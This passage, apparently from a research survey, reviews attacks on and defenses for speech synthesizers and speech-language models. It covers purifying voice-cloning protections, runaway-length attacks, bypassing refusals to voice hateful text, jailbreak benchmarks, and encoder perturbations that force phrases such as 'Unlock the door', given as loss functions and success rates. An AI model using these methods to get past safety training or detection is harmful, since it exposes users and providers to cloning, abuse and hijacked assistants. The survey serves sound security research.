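| How the system copied the voice | Systems | Similarity, unprotected → protected | Word error rate, unprotected → protected |
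|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the recordings | 6 | 0.69 → 0.12 | 5% → 64% |
| One short recording | 7 | 0.60 → 0.16 | 2% → 22% |
| One short recording, without a speaker encoder | 3 | 0.62 → 0.12 | 8% → 49% |

Average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.20 on the services of ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, although the researchers had no access to the underlying models. On Step-Audio-TTS, it fell from 0.58 to almost zero. This result is especially relevant to integrated models because Step-Audio-TTS is derived from a general speech model.

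The effect on pronunciation was less consistent. Seven of the ten systems that copied a voice from one recording kept an error rate of about 11% or less, so their speech was still clear, although the voice was wrong.

The protection is also easy to hear. The speech was only 18.5 dB above the perturbation, so the perturbation had about an eighth of the speech's amplitude. The protected recordings scored 1.9 on a standard measure of sound quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. Zhang and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible, but explain in an appendix that they mean the recording remains usable. Protecting one clip took 98 seconds on a high-end graphics card.

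### Removing the protection

An attacker who suspects that a recording is protected can clean it before cloning the voice, a step called purification. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three protections against purification, using six cloning methods. It assumes that the attacker can obtain only protected recordings and does not know which protection the speaker used.

Existing purifiers removed much of the perturbation but also blurred the differences between speakers, which made the clones worse. Fan and colleagues therefore purify in two stages. A diffusion model first adds noise to the recording to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step. A second model restores detail, guided by what each speech sound in the recording typically looks like. This works because most protections disturb the voice but leave the words intact. The two-stage method defeated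 the protections more often than earlier purifiers did, and it was hard to counter even for a protector with full access to the purifier. Fan and colleagues warn that protective perturbations may give people a false sense of security.

*TTS-Guard* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a synthesizer, reports that Fan and colleagues' purifier reduced AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove E2E-VGuard's perturbation with two noise-removal programs and a range of filters and format conversions. After noise removal, similarity on two synthesizers was still only 0.22 to 0.26, but the cloned speech became much easier to understand. With the stronger program, its error rate on VITS, one of the two synthesizers, fell from 96% to 34%. The protection also survived playback through a laptop loudspeaker and re-recording by a phone a meter away. None of these tests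 used a diffusion purifier like Fan and colleagues'. E2E-VGuard might hinder such a purifier because the purifier's second stage needs a transcript, but an attacker can type out a few seconds of speech by hand.

Later work has answered only part of the objection. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) reports that a speaker-verification system still rejected more than 90% of clones after four common cleaning operations. However, the test covered only one cloning model, and Fan and colleagues had already described such simple operations as easy to use but ineffective. The method's clearer advantage is speed, as it takes one to four seconds per recording. *MUTE* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) protects speech against use in fake talking-head videos. It concentrates the perturbation where the speech is loudest, because noise removal is less likely to affect it there. The paper reports that the perturbation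 still spoils the lip movements after denoising.

Even with better perturbations, the speaker will remain at a disadvantage, because the speaker has to protect a recording before publishing it, while an attacker can keep the file and wait for a better purifier.

### Making a synthesizer run long

TTSlow, by Gao and colleagues, searches for small changes to the input that make a synthesizer produce far more sound than the text requires, which wastes time and energy. They attacked two models that set the length of speech differently. SpeechT5 generates sound step by step and predicts at each step whether to stop, so the attack makes stopping less likely. VITS predicts the duration of each part of the text in advance, so the attack lengthens those predictions. In both cases the attacker uses the model's gradients to change either the speaker embedding or a few characters of the text, sometimes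 replacing them with characters that look almost identical.

The researchers used 100 sentences from each of three datasets and counted an attack as successful if it made the speech at least 20% longer. The success rate averaged 90.39% across all combinations of model, dataset and method. The average increase in length ranged from 31% to 313%. The lengthened recordings often contained repeated phrases, noise or long silences.

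The success rate overstates the attack's precision. On SpeechT5, changing characters without optimization succeeded for 80% of the sentences in one dataset and 64% in another. Lengthening a five-second announcement to six seconds also counts as a success, although few listeners would notice. The increases of 200% and more are stronger evidence of a weakness, but they came from changes to SpeechT5's speaker embedding, which users of a service may be unable to alter. Gao and colleagues left synthesizers built on language models to future work.

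### Making a synthesizer read hateful text aloud

Chen and colleagues studied harmful content rather than unauthorized voice cloning. They gave speech synthesizers hateful comments to read aloud, including 413 English texts from YouTube and Reddit and 881 Chinese texts from Zhihu and Tieba, and made ten attempts for each. The table shows how often the systems refused a direct request.

| System | English comments | Chinese comments |
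|---|---|---|
| Google's conventional synthesizer | 0% | 0% |
| IndexTTS (ByteDance) | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo (Alibaba) | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts (OpenAI) | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio (OpenAI) | 87% | 36% |

The conventional synthesizers have no safety training and read aloud any text they receive. GPT-4o-mini-tts, a version of GPT-4o-mini-audio specialized for reading aloud, refused about half as many English attempts as the original model. Chen and colleagues suspect that the specialization weakened the safety training.

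They then tried five ways to bypass refusals by commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with only an ordinary customer's access. They tested only sentences that a system had refused in all ten direct attempts. On a set of short sentences, two of the methods reduced refusals by GPT-4o-mini-tts and Google's Gemini-2.5-live from 100% to zero. GPT-4o-mini-audio was more resistant, but combining two methods lowered its refusal rate on the English comments to 13.6% of attempts.

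How much harm this adds is debatable, because the attacker already has the text and conventional synthesizers will read it without any attack. Chen and colleagues counter that a synthetic voice hides the attacker's identity, that the best voices are more persuasive, and that a recording in a provider's well-known voice can damage the provider's reputation.

Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of detecting harmful output. A platform that receives the audio can transcribe it with Whisper and check the transcript, which caught at least 66% of the harmful recordings from GPT-4o-mini-audio. But the detection rate fell sharply when the attacker added a perturbation that made Whisper transcribe the speech incorrectly. The provider is in a better position because it can check the model's text stream, if there is one, before releasing the audio. This caught between 57% and 93% of harmful outputs,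 depending on the method of attack. The researchers were surprised to find that OpenAI's models lacked such a check.

In all of these attacks, the speech synthesis model speaks words that someone else supplies. A provider can compare the speech with the supplied text and easily detect speech that runs far beyond it. A speech-to-speech model also decides what to say, so a harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful answer, and the provider has no script to compare it with. Because the model decides when to stop and how to sound, it could also produce endless answers or start to imitate the user's voice during a dialogue.

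## Which integrated models have been tested

Counting papers is a simple way to check Cheng and colleagues' claim that speech security research mainly concerns recognition or synthesis. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 adversarial methods for audio and video models. Sixteen target speech recognizers, and only one, a set of attacks on voice chat, targets language models that take in speech. About a year later, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nearly 30 studies of attacks on language models that take in speech, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

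These lists cover different things, because Wen and colleagues list jailbreaks separately and Feng and colleagues cover little else. Even so, the claim Cheng and colleagues made in August 2026 fits the literature of mid-2025 better than the literature at the time they made it. Older surveys may have helped the claim persist. Luo and colleagues note that specialized surveys have mostly dealt with deepfake detection and voice authentication.

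The number of papers can also overstate how much has been tested, because ten papers can attack the same model and a benchmark can rerun other people's attacks. It is more useful to know which models people have tested, under what conditions, and whether anyone examined the spoken answer.

### What developers publish

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, reviewed the documents that developers publish about their own models. They covered 38 speech models that can follow open-ended instructions, four of them proprietary, choosing the newest in each family. They searched each model's technical report and model card for words such as "jailbreak", "security", "fairness" and "attack".

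Researchers who reviewed 38 models found documented safety evaluations for 11. The developers of three more addressed safety but did not say which languages they had tested. Only three of the 38 models came with any evaluation in a language other than English: SeaLLMs-Audio, Raon Speech and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. Microsoft covered the most languages, eight, but did not release the data.

Savoldi and colleagues define safety to include fairness and toxicity as well as resistance to attack, so a developer who only checked a model for offensive language would count among the 11. Probably fewer than 11 developers published a security test, but the review does not give the number.

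Tests of spoken answers are even rarer. Of the 11 evaluations, only the one for Raon Speech lists speech as an output. The other ten list only text, although some of those models, including Qwen3-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat, can produce speech.

The review found little about attacks through speech on the four proprietary models. Google reports attack tests for Gemini 3 but lists only text and images as inputs. Amazon reports tests for Nova 2.0 Sonic but doesn't list the languages or types of input. OpenAI describes safety measures for GPT-realtime-2 but no attack tests, and the review found nothing on safety for xAI's Grok Voice Agent. These companies may have run tests that they did not publish, or published them in documents that the review did not cover.

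### How eight models handled ordinary requests

Savoldi and colleagues also tested eight models themselves on a new benchmark, RedVox. Its requests are in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Fifty-two researchers adapted them from two text benchmarks, one about dangerous or illegal acts and the other about stereotypes. In the spoken version, a participant reads a statement aloud, for example that women are less logical than men, and a typed question asks the model whether it agrees. In the other version, the entire request is typed and the recording contains only silence or background noise.

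RedVox shows how models respond when an ordinary user makes a harmful request. It includes no attempts to trick the models, so a determined attacker would probably get more harmful answers from them.

GPT-5.5, a text model from OpenAI, sorted the answers into four groups. An answer is "safe" if the model understood the request and discouraged it, and "safe by accident" if the model misunderstood the request and said something harmless. "Controversial" answers are harmful only in some contexts, and "unsafe" answers support or comply with the request. The table gives percentages of all answers, rounded down to whole numbers.

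| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3% | 7% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 | 5% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Voxtral | 21% | 18% | 0% |

GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe answers, but 9.9% of its answers were safe only because it misunderstood the request, more than twice the share for any other model except Phi-4-Multimodal. If only answers that show understanding count as safe, GPT-realtime-2 scores about 85% and Qwen3-Omni, whose weights anyone can download, about 87%. GPT-realtime-2 might have refused all the requests it misunderstood had it understood them, but misunderstanding gives little protection because a user can repeat the request more clearly. Savoldi and colleagues also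 found that non-native speakers of English got more of these accidentally safe answers from GPT-realtime-2, which suggests that it had trouble with their accents.

Across all eight models, 5.1% of answers to English requests were unsafe, compared with 10.0% of answers to requests in the other four languages. Most of the 11 developers published safety evaluations only in English, which would not show this difference.

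For most of the open models, adding a recording to a typed request made harmful or controversial answers more common, even when the recording was silent. With Voxtral, the increase was as much as 20 percentage points. Spoken requests were the most likely to get such answers.

Well-documented models did not always behave safely. Phi-4-Multimodal, among the best-documented models in the review, gave harmful or controversial answers to as many as 44% of requests in one test condition. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, although it had no published attack tests.

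### Which models researchers attack

Outside researchers have tested a wider range of models. *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested six models against altered wording, mismatched emotion and added noise. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models against eight kinds of jailbreak. The table compares the coverage of these studies, Cheng and colleagues' attack, and RedVox.

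| Study | Models tested | Able to answer in speech | Output judged | Access | Sound supplied as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | SpeechGPT, SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | At least 3 of 6 | Text | Black-box | Files |
| Peng and colleagues, 2025 | SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, DiVA, Freeze-Omni, VITA-1.0, VITA-1.5, SpeechGPT, Spirit LM, GLM-4-Voice, GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash | At least 7 of 12 | Text | Mostly black-box | Files |
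| Savoldi and colleagues, 2026 (no attack) | Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral, Qwen3-Omni, Gemma 4, two versions of Gemini 3.1, GPT-realtime-2 | At least 2 of 8 | Text | Black-box | Files |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2026 | LFM2.5-Audio, Fun-Audio-Chat, Qwen2-Audio | 2 of 3 | Length and waveform; quality from text | White-box | Files |

Qwen2-Audio is the only model in all four studies. It is convenient to attack because its weights are public and earlier results are available for comparison. But it dates from 2024 and answers only in text, and Alibaba has since released several newer speech models. Researchers know less about integrated models in general than the number of papers suggests, because some of the findings are only about Qwen2-Audio.

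The table shows that at least seven of the 12 models Peng and colleagues tested can produce speech, as can at least three of Yang and colleagues' six, but the researchers judged the text. Yang and colleagues used human raters as well as computed scores, but the raters also worked from transcribed text.

Examining only the text of a model's answers is enough to judge many jailbreaks, since forbidden instructions are as harmful in writing as in speech. For other attacks, the text can hide the damage. Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the text of attacked answers with the text of normal ones, and it gave the attacked answers an average of 4.75 out of 5 for quality, even though 84% of the attacks had driven the output to its maximum length.

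The attack also lengthened Qwen2-Audio's answers, but these are text, so the silence that filled the attacked speech cannot explain the added length. Cheng and colleagues' evidence about runaway speech therefore comes from two models, LFM2.5-Audio and Fun-Audio-Chat. None of the other three studies measured runaway output. This fits Cheng and colleagues' narrower claim that denial of service is largely unexplored, but three studies are too few to confirm it.

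Chen and colleagues' tests with hateful comments are an exception to the focus on text, because their attacker wanted the recording itself. However, the tests did not cover answers that a model composes itself.

All four studies in the table used audio files, and none played an attack through a loudspeaker. Feng and colleagues used synthetic speech to compare attacks on ten open models. Among other things, they did not test commercial services, full-duplex models or over-the-air attacks. They cite one 2026 study in which Sadasivan and colleagues designed perturbations to survive physical playback.

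Full-duplex models have received even less attention. Peng and colleagues' benchmark includes some models that can handle interruptions, such as VITA-1.5, but it submits finished recordings and grades the reply. Moshi is in none of the four studies, and Savoldi and colleagues did not include it among the 38 models they reviewed. They did include MiniCPM-o 4.5, which its developers present as a step towards real-time full-duplex conversation, and found no safety evaluation for it.

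### Attempts at a common test

Peng and colleagues wanted jailbreak research on integrated models to have a common test, as research on speech recognizers already does. They say the existing research is fragmented because of incompatible code and the cost of generating speech for experiments.

The benchmark starts with 246 harmful requests from four text benchmarks. Four of its eight attacks rewrite a request as text and then convert it to speech, and the other four were designed for audio. With all the variations, the benchmark contains 245,355 recordings, or more than 1,000 hours of audio. GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and an attack succeeds if the score is 4 or higher. The scoring appears reliable because, on 180 answers that people also judged, GPT-4o wrongly counted a success in only 1.7% of cases.

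The attacks do not get the same number of tries, however. One, based on a role-play script, gets a single try per request. Another rewrites the request in 40 persuasive ways and succeeds if any of them works. A third makes 600 randomly edited copies of the recording. If each try had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

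If each try has a 1% chance of success and tries are independent, an attack succeeds at least once in 33% of cases with 40 tries and in 99.8% of cases with 600. Real tries are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse similar ones. But two attacks that are equally weak on each try can end up at opposite ends of a ranking if one is allowed many more tries. A high success rate after 600 tries still matters if a service lets users try that often.

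*Audio Jailbreak* (2025) presents AJailBench as the first benchmark for jailbreaks of integrated models, and *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) describes its own as the most extensive to date. Peng and colleagues claim to be the first to evaluate a diverse range of existing attacks together.

None of the three has become the standard. In 2026, Feng and colleagues still found that studies used different models, prompts, numbers of tries and definitions of success. Their own comparison used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a text benchmark, and allowed 20 tries for attacks that work by repetition, while Peng and colleagues had allowed 600. If each try independently had a 1% chance of success, an attack would succeed 18% of the time with 20 tries and over 99% of the time with 600, so the same model could look much safer in one study than in the other.

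## Attacks through the audio encoder and speech tokenizer

If an integrated model works like a recognizer followed by a language model, the many known attacks on recognizers should apply to it too. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives the best evidence that some integrated models do work this way, at least on ordinary recordings.

### Comparing an integrated model with its own cascade

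Billa calls a task "text-sufficient" when the sound adds almost nothing to the words, as in sorting news items by topic:

information about the answer in the audio − information about the answer in the transcript ≈ 0

On such tasks, the hypothesis predicts that an integrated model and a cascade will give the same answer to each question, including the same wrong answers, if both contain the same language model. If their language models differ, that could explain a difference in answers that has nothing to do with sound. Billa therefore used matched-backbone testing, which pairs a speech recognizer with the integrated model's own language model. Whisper-large-v3 supplied the transcripts, and the language models were Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash has private weights, so Billa could only compare it with a cascade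 built on a different language model.

Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93 when sorting news by topic, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Between Ultravox and a cascade with a different language model, kappa on common-sense questions was only 0.65.

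The two systems also made similar errors. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In one question about a "mountie", both mistook the word for "Amante" and answered New York instead of Toronto. Such shared mistakes suggest that a sound that misleads a recognizer could also mislead an integrated model. But in 81% of the shared errors on news, both systems had recognized the words correctly, so those errors came from the language model and are little evidence of how either system handles sound.

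Qwen2-Audio, the model researchers have attacked most often, fits the hypothesis less well. Its kappa on text-sufficient tasks ranged from 0.54 to 0.85, and matching the language model hardly raised it.

### Looking for the transcript inside

Billa then looked for the words in the hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. After the last layer, a language model converts a vector into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers, which shows what text the model would output if it stopped there.

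Almost none of the tokens decoded from Ultravox's first layers matched the words in the recording, but by layer 31 the share had risen to 34%. A passage about the House of Commons on April 27th 1992 came out as "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio's share of matching tokens peaked at 23%, and its decoded text included fragments in several languages.

To test how useful Ultravox's decoded text was, Billa gave it to a separate copy of Llama. The copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (kappa 0.94), because a few keywords are enough to identify a topic. Agreement was much lower on whether sentences were positive or negative (kappa 0.14), probably because the decoded text often loses words such as "not". A safety filter run on this text would have the same problem.

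Billa tested whether the models use the text they contain by removing it with LEACE. This method deletes the directions in the hidden states from which a linear classifier could predict a chosen property, in this case the first word of the recording. Deleting these directions at nine layers reduced accuracy on news topics from 83% to zero for Ultravox and from 81% to zero for Qwen2-Audio. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy only to 79% and 74%, respectively.

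Billa concludes that both models need the text information to do these tasks. But accuracy also fell to zero on the positive-or-negative task, where guessing would score about 50%, so the models must have stopped giving valid answers. Billa applied the deletion while the models were generating their answers too, which may have damaged their ability to write as well as their access to the recording. A narrower deletion, aimed at sequences of characters, lowered Ultravox's accuracy on that task from 86% to 64%, which is better evidence that the model relies partly on something like a transcript.

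### Noise is not an attack

When background voices were as loud as the speaker (0 dB), the better of Billa's two reference cascades lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points on text-sufficient tasks, while the integrated models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the three tasks. On positive and negative sentences, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2 points ahead of the cascade on clean recordings to 5.6 points behind. This 7.6-point reversal was the largest, but the two systems use different language models, so the handling of sound may not explain all of it.

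Billa did not test any attacks, and all the models answered in text. Two systems can agree on ordinary recordings and still fail under different perturbations. Nafez and colleagues' pairs of recognizers differed only in their random seed, yet attacks made for one were somewhat less effective on the other. There is stronger reason to expect attacks to transfer between two systems that contain the same encoder.

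### One encoder behind many models

Training a good audio encoder takes a lot of speech, so developers often start from a public one, which an attacker can study even if the rest of the model is private. Sound can influence the language model only through the encoder's output. If a perturbation to some audio makes the encoder's output nearly match its output for a spoken command, the language model can barely tell the perturbed audio from the command.

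Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tested this idea on Qwen2-Audio. Their attacker can compute gradients through the encoder but has no access to the weights or gradients of the language model. They call this "gray-box" access. The attacker first synthesizes a recording of the desired phrase and runs it through the encoder. A search then looks for one perturbation δ that moves many different recordings x toward that result:

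minimize the average over x and over frames of 1 − cosine(Enc(x + δ), Enc(target phrase))

The loss reaches zero when every frame's vector points in the same direction as the target's. No sample of δ may exceed 0.02, where 1 is the largest value a file can hold. The researchers computed one perturbation per phrase on a collection of audiobook readings, then added it to 1,000 recordings from each of three other sets. The table gives the success rates.

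| Target phrase | Read speech | Telephone-style speech, three accents | One-second keywords | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 79.4% | 78.1% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| "Unlock the door" | 94.5% | 97.7% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| "I will delete your data" | 89.0% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise under the same limit never succeeded. Leaving out the language model also made the search 3.7 times faster and halved the memory it needed. At the reported speed, the 30,000 steps used to get these results would take about an hour on one graphics card. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour to alter a single recording.

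An attempt counted as successful if the model's transcription matched the target phrase, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. Spelling variants of "Hey Qwen" were also accepted. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can make Qwen2-Audio transcribe a recording as a phrase of the attacker's choice, but not that an assistant would then unlock a door or that the attack would overcome a refusal.

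Ziv and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible, but they support this with spectrograms and report no listening test. If speech has an average amplitude of 0.1 and the perturbation stays close to its limit, the perturbation is only 14 dB quieter than the speech, and many people would notice it. Ziv and colleagues also report no test over the air.

The largest gap is in the evidence for Ziv and colleagues' warning that one public encoder could expose many private models, since they attacked only one model. Developers often keep training an encoder after adopting it, as Alibaba did with Whisper's, so a private copy may differ from the public original. Nafez and colleagues' results suggest that this training offers little protection against attacks that only cause errors, but nobody has shown the same for a perturbation that must make an integrated model produce a chosen phrase.

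### Reaching an encoder the attacker does not have

An attack on one encoder may do little to another. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos, changing only the soundtrack. On VideoLLaMA2, it compared six ways of computing a perturbation, each aimed at a different part of the model. Pushing the audio encoder's vectors away from their normal direction worked best, making 89% of the previously correct answers wrong. Directly lowering the probability of the correct answer made only 10% wrong.

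The same perturbation had less effect on other encoders. It lowered the cosine similarity between normal and attacked vectors to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder, but only to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-Omni's and 0.70 on Qwen3-Omni's. It also worked poorly against VideoLLaMA2 on unfamiliar material, turning 13% of its correct answers about musical performances into wrong ones. Hussain and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.8 dB, so the perturbation was stronger than the soundtrack, although they describe the distortion as low.

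An attacker can try to overcome this by attacking several encoders at once. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) does this with four surrogates, which are public stand-ins for the target systems: the encoders of Whisper and HuBERT (a model trained on speech without transcripts), a speech tokenizer used in the synthesizer CosyVoice, and a standard set of acoustic measurements. The attack searches for a perturbation that, for all four surrogates together, lowers the cosine similarity between the outputs for the original and the perturbed recording. A penalty keeps the perturbation near the masking threshold. Because the search has no target sentence, the attacker can destroy the meaning of a recording but cannot choose a new one.

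The researchers tested the perturbed files on recognizers that the search had not used. With an English audiobook voice, word error rates on three commercial services rose from between 2% and 4% to 20% for ByteDance's Doubao, 46% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and 50% for iFlytek. Random noise of similar loudness raised none of these rates above 7%. In Chinese, Doubao's error rate rose only from 1% to 6%.

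They also had four integrated models transcribe the recordings, and the error rate averaged 58% across 11 combinations of model and dataset. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate reached 81% on Chinese speech, although the researchers had no access to its internals. Qwen2-Audio's rose from 3% to 97% on the English voice, but its encoder descends from Whisper's, which was one of the surrogates. The Qwen2-Audio result is therefore better evidence that attacks transfer through shared encoders than that they transfer to unfamiliar ones.

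The researchers also had the models answer 100 questions about recordings, because transcription is not the main use of an integrated model. A language model graded the answers, and the average score fell from 7.58 to 5.48. All four models got worse, but none stopped giving useful answers. The questions and the transcription tests used different recordings, so the two results do not show how much a wrong transcript harms an answer.

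The perturbation is audible. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality of four attacked recordings at 3.01 out of 5 on average. Zhang and colleagues treat 3 as the limit of what listeners accept and compare the noise to that of a café or street, but the 95% interval, about 2.7 to 3.3, extends below that limit. The listeners could still follow the words, rating their clarity at 4.32. The researchers say they aimed for a usable recording and did not try to make the change inaudible. This suits someone who wants to keep a recording from being transcribed, but is less suitable for an attacker whose victim is listening.

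Two noise-removal programs did not undo most of the damage. Purification with a diffusion model worked better, lowering one recognizer's error rate from 104% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that defenders lack effective countermeasures, which seems too pessimistic given that reduction.

### Vectors and codes as obstacles

Zhang and colleagues use "speech tokenizer" for any front end that feeds a speech model, including encoders like Qwen2-Audio's that output only vectors. A tokenizer in the narrower sense also replaces each of the encoder's vectors with the closest entry in a codebook. This step creates one problem for attackers and another for defenders.

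Discrete speech tokens are harder to attack with gradients than continuous vectors, because a small change to a value may leave its code unchanged. Suppose a codebook has entries at 1 and 2, so the boundary between them is at 1.5. Moving a value from 1.1 to 1.2 does not change the code, so the gradient is zero and does not show the attacker which way to move the value.

Researchers have found several ways around the obstacle. *AdvWave* (2024), a jailbreak method, first searches for codes that produce the desired answer, then for a sound that the tokenizer will turn into those codes. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) estimates the missing gradient by sampling. Both methods also use the language model's gradients. Zhang and colleagues need neither a two-part search nor an estimated gradient, because they attack the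 vectors before the codebook lookup and the resulting errors carry through the lookup.

Small changes near the boundary between two codebook entries are a problem for the defender. If the entries are 1 and 2, a change from 1.49 to 1.51 selects a different entry, and the language model receives the full difference between the two. *StableToken* (2025), which proposes a steadier tokenizer, reports that even imperceptible noise can change the codes drastically.

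Zhang and colleagues measured how a perturbation grows as it passes through CosyVoice's tokenizer. At each stage, they divided the size of the change by the size of the original signal. The ratio rose from 0.15 in the waveform to 0.77 in the spectrogram and 1.52 in the encoder's output. After the lookup, more than 99% of the codes were different.

However, a change in the codes does not always change the message, so counting changed codes is a poor way to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Random noise with the same energy as the attack changed 56% of this tokenizer's codes, but the word error rate of a HuBERT recognizer stayed below 10% under such noise. The attack raised that rate to 193%.

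In their survey, Luo and colleagues expected continuous vectors to leave more room for perturbations than codes do. The available tests neither confirm nor refute this. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) compared the two kinds of input under the same conditions and found continuous features more robust across varied recordings, which is different from resisting an attacker's search for perturbations. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) points out that the choice of input also changes what an attacker can manipulate. Inserting codes directly is easier than finding a sound that produces them, but users of a voice service can normally submit only sound.

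### Repairing the front end

Fixing a shared encoder can protect the models that use it, just as a weakness in the encoder can expose them. Zhang and colleagues trained a tokenizer, ROSETok, to give noisy recordings nearly the same internal representation that Whisper gives the clean versions. They then trained a second version on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack. To compare tokenizers, they connected each to a small language model, trained it on clean recordings to recognize the intent of spoken commands, and scored the results.

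| Input to the language model | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer, vectors | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, vectors before the lookup | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, codes after the lookup | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
| ROSETok, first version, vectors | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, trained on the attack, vectors | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken was almost unaffected by random noise but still failed under attack. Its two rows come closest to a direct comparison of vectors and codes, and the codes gave no extra protection.

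ROSETok's 77.9 is probably too favorable, because the researchers tested the second version against the same attack they had trained it on. They do not report an attack computed on ROSETok itself, which an informed attacker would try. When Nafez and colleagues attacked their own defended recognizers this way, much of the defense's benefit disappeared.

Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, tested attackers with full access to the defended system. They hardened three public encoders, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, before choosing tasks for them. Their training keeps the vectors steady in every layer, because a later developer may use any layer. They then added simple classifiers for keywords, intents, speakers and emotions.

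Without the defense, perturbations 30 dB below the speech left between 0.5% and 7.5% of the answers correct. With the defense and an adjustment to each classifier, between 30% and 73% stayed correct, but accuracy on clean recordings fell by an average of 3.2 points. Hardening an encoder took about 19 hours on one graphics card and had to be done only once. None of these systems had a language model behind the encoder, so it is still unknown whether the defense would protect an integrated model.

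### Which findings carry over

Small computed changes to a recording can disrupt an encoder far more than random noise does, and of the findings from speech recognition, this one carries over best to integrated models. Zhang and colleagues showed it by testing the same files on both kinds of system. Reusable sounds also carry over. Ziv and colleagues' perturbations worked on speech they had not been computed for, but the evidence covers only one model, and the attacker had its encoder.

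Attacks that depend on a recognizer's decoder are less likely to carry over to integrated models. *Muting Whisper* (2024), for example, reports that the sound that imitates Whisper's end token is specific to each Whisper model. Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder but replaces the decoder with a different language model, so an attacker would have to find a new sound. Attacks that force a recognizer to output a chosen sentence transfer poorly to other recognizers, and none of these studies transferred such an attack from one integrated model to another.

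Nobody has yet attacked an integrated model and its matched cascade with the same recordings. Billa's pairs would make this fairly easy. A researcher could compute perturbations on a public encoder, play the files to both systems and check whether they fail on the same requests. If they do, defenses developed for recognizers are a sensible starting point for integrated models. If the integrated model fails where the cascade does not, the extra information it takes from the sound may make it more vulnerable.

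Comparing vectors with codes would require two models that differ only in the codebook lookup, and an attacker who adapts to each. StableToken's two rows come from an attack computed on other encoders, and the language model used for those rows had 135 million parameters, compared with about 7 billion in Qwen2-Audio.

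## Sound perturbations aimed at the whole model

An attack on the encoder alone can make an integrated model misinterpret audio, but the search for a perturbation doesn't account for the language model's refusals. To get past the refusals, researchers compute the perturbation through the entire model, so it also has to overcome the safety training.

### From a transcript to a behavior

To force a false transcript t, Carlini and Wagner searched for a perturbation δ that would

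minimize ‖δ‖² + c × loss(x + δ, t), with δ below a loudness limit

Most attacks on the behavior of an integrated model have an objective of this form:

minimize the sum over i of −log P(yᵢ | Adp(Enc(x + δ)), instructions, y₁ to yᵢ₋₁), with or without a limit on δ

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the opening the attacker wants, usually the first words of an answer that agrees to a harmful request. The attacker specifies only this opening, and the model generates the rest. The method comes from attacks on text models, which tend to give the forbidden answer once they have begun by agreeing.

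| Part of the objective | Recognizer | Integrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Recording x | Any speech or music | A request the model should refuse, or another sound |
| Target | The entire false transcript | Usually only the first words of the answer |
| Path of the gradient | The recognizer | Encoder, adapter and language model |
| What the search works against | Accurate transcription | Accurate understanding and safety training |
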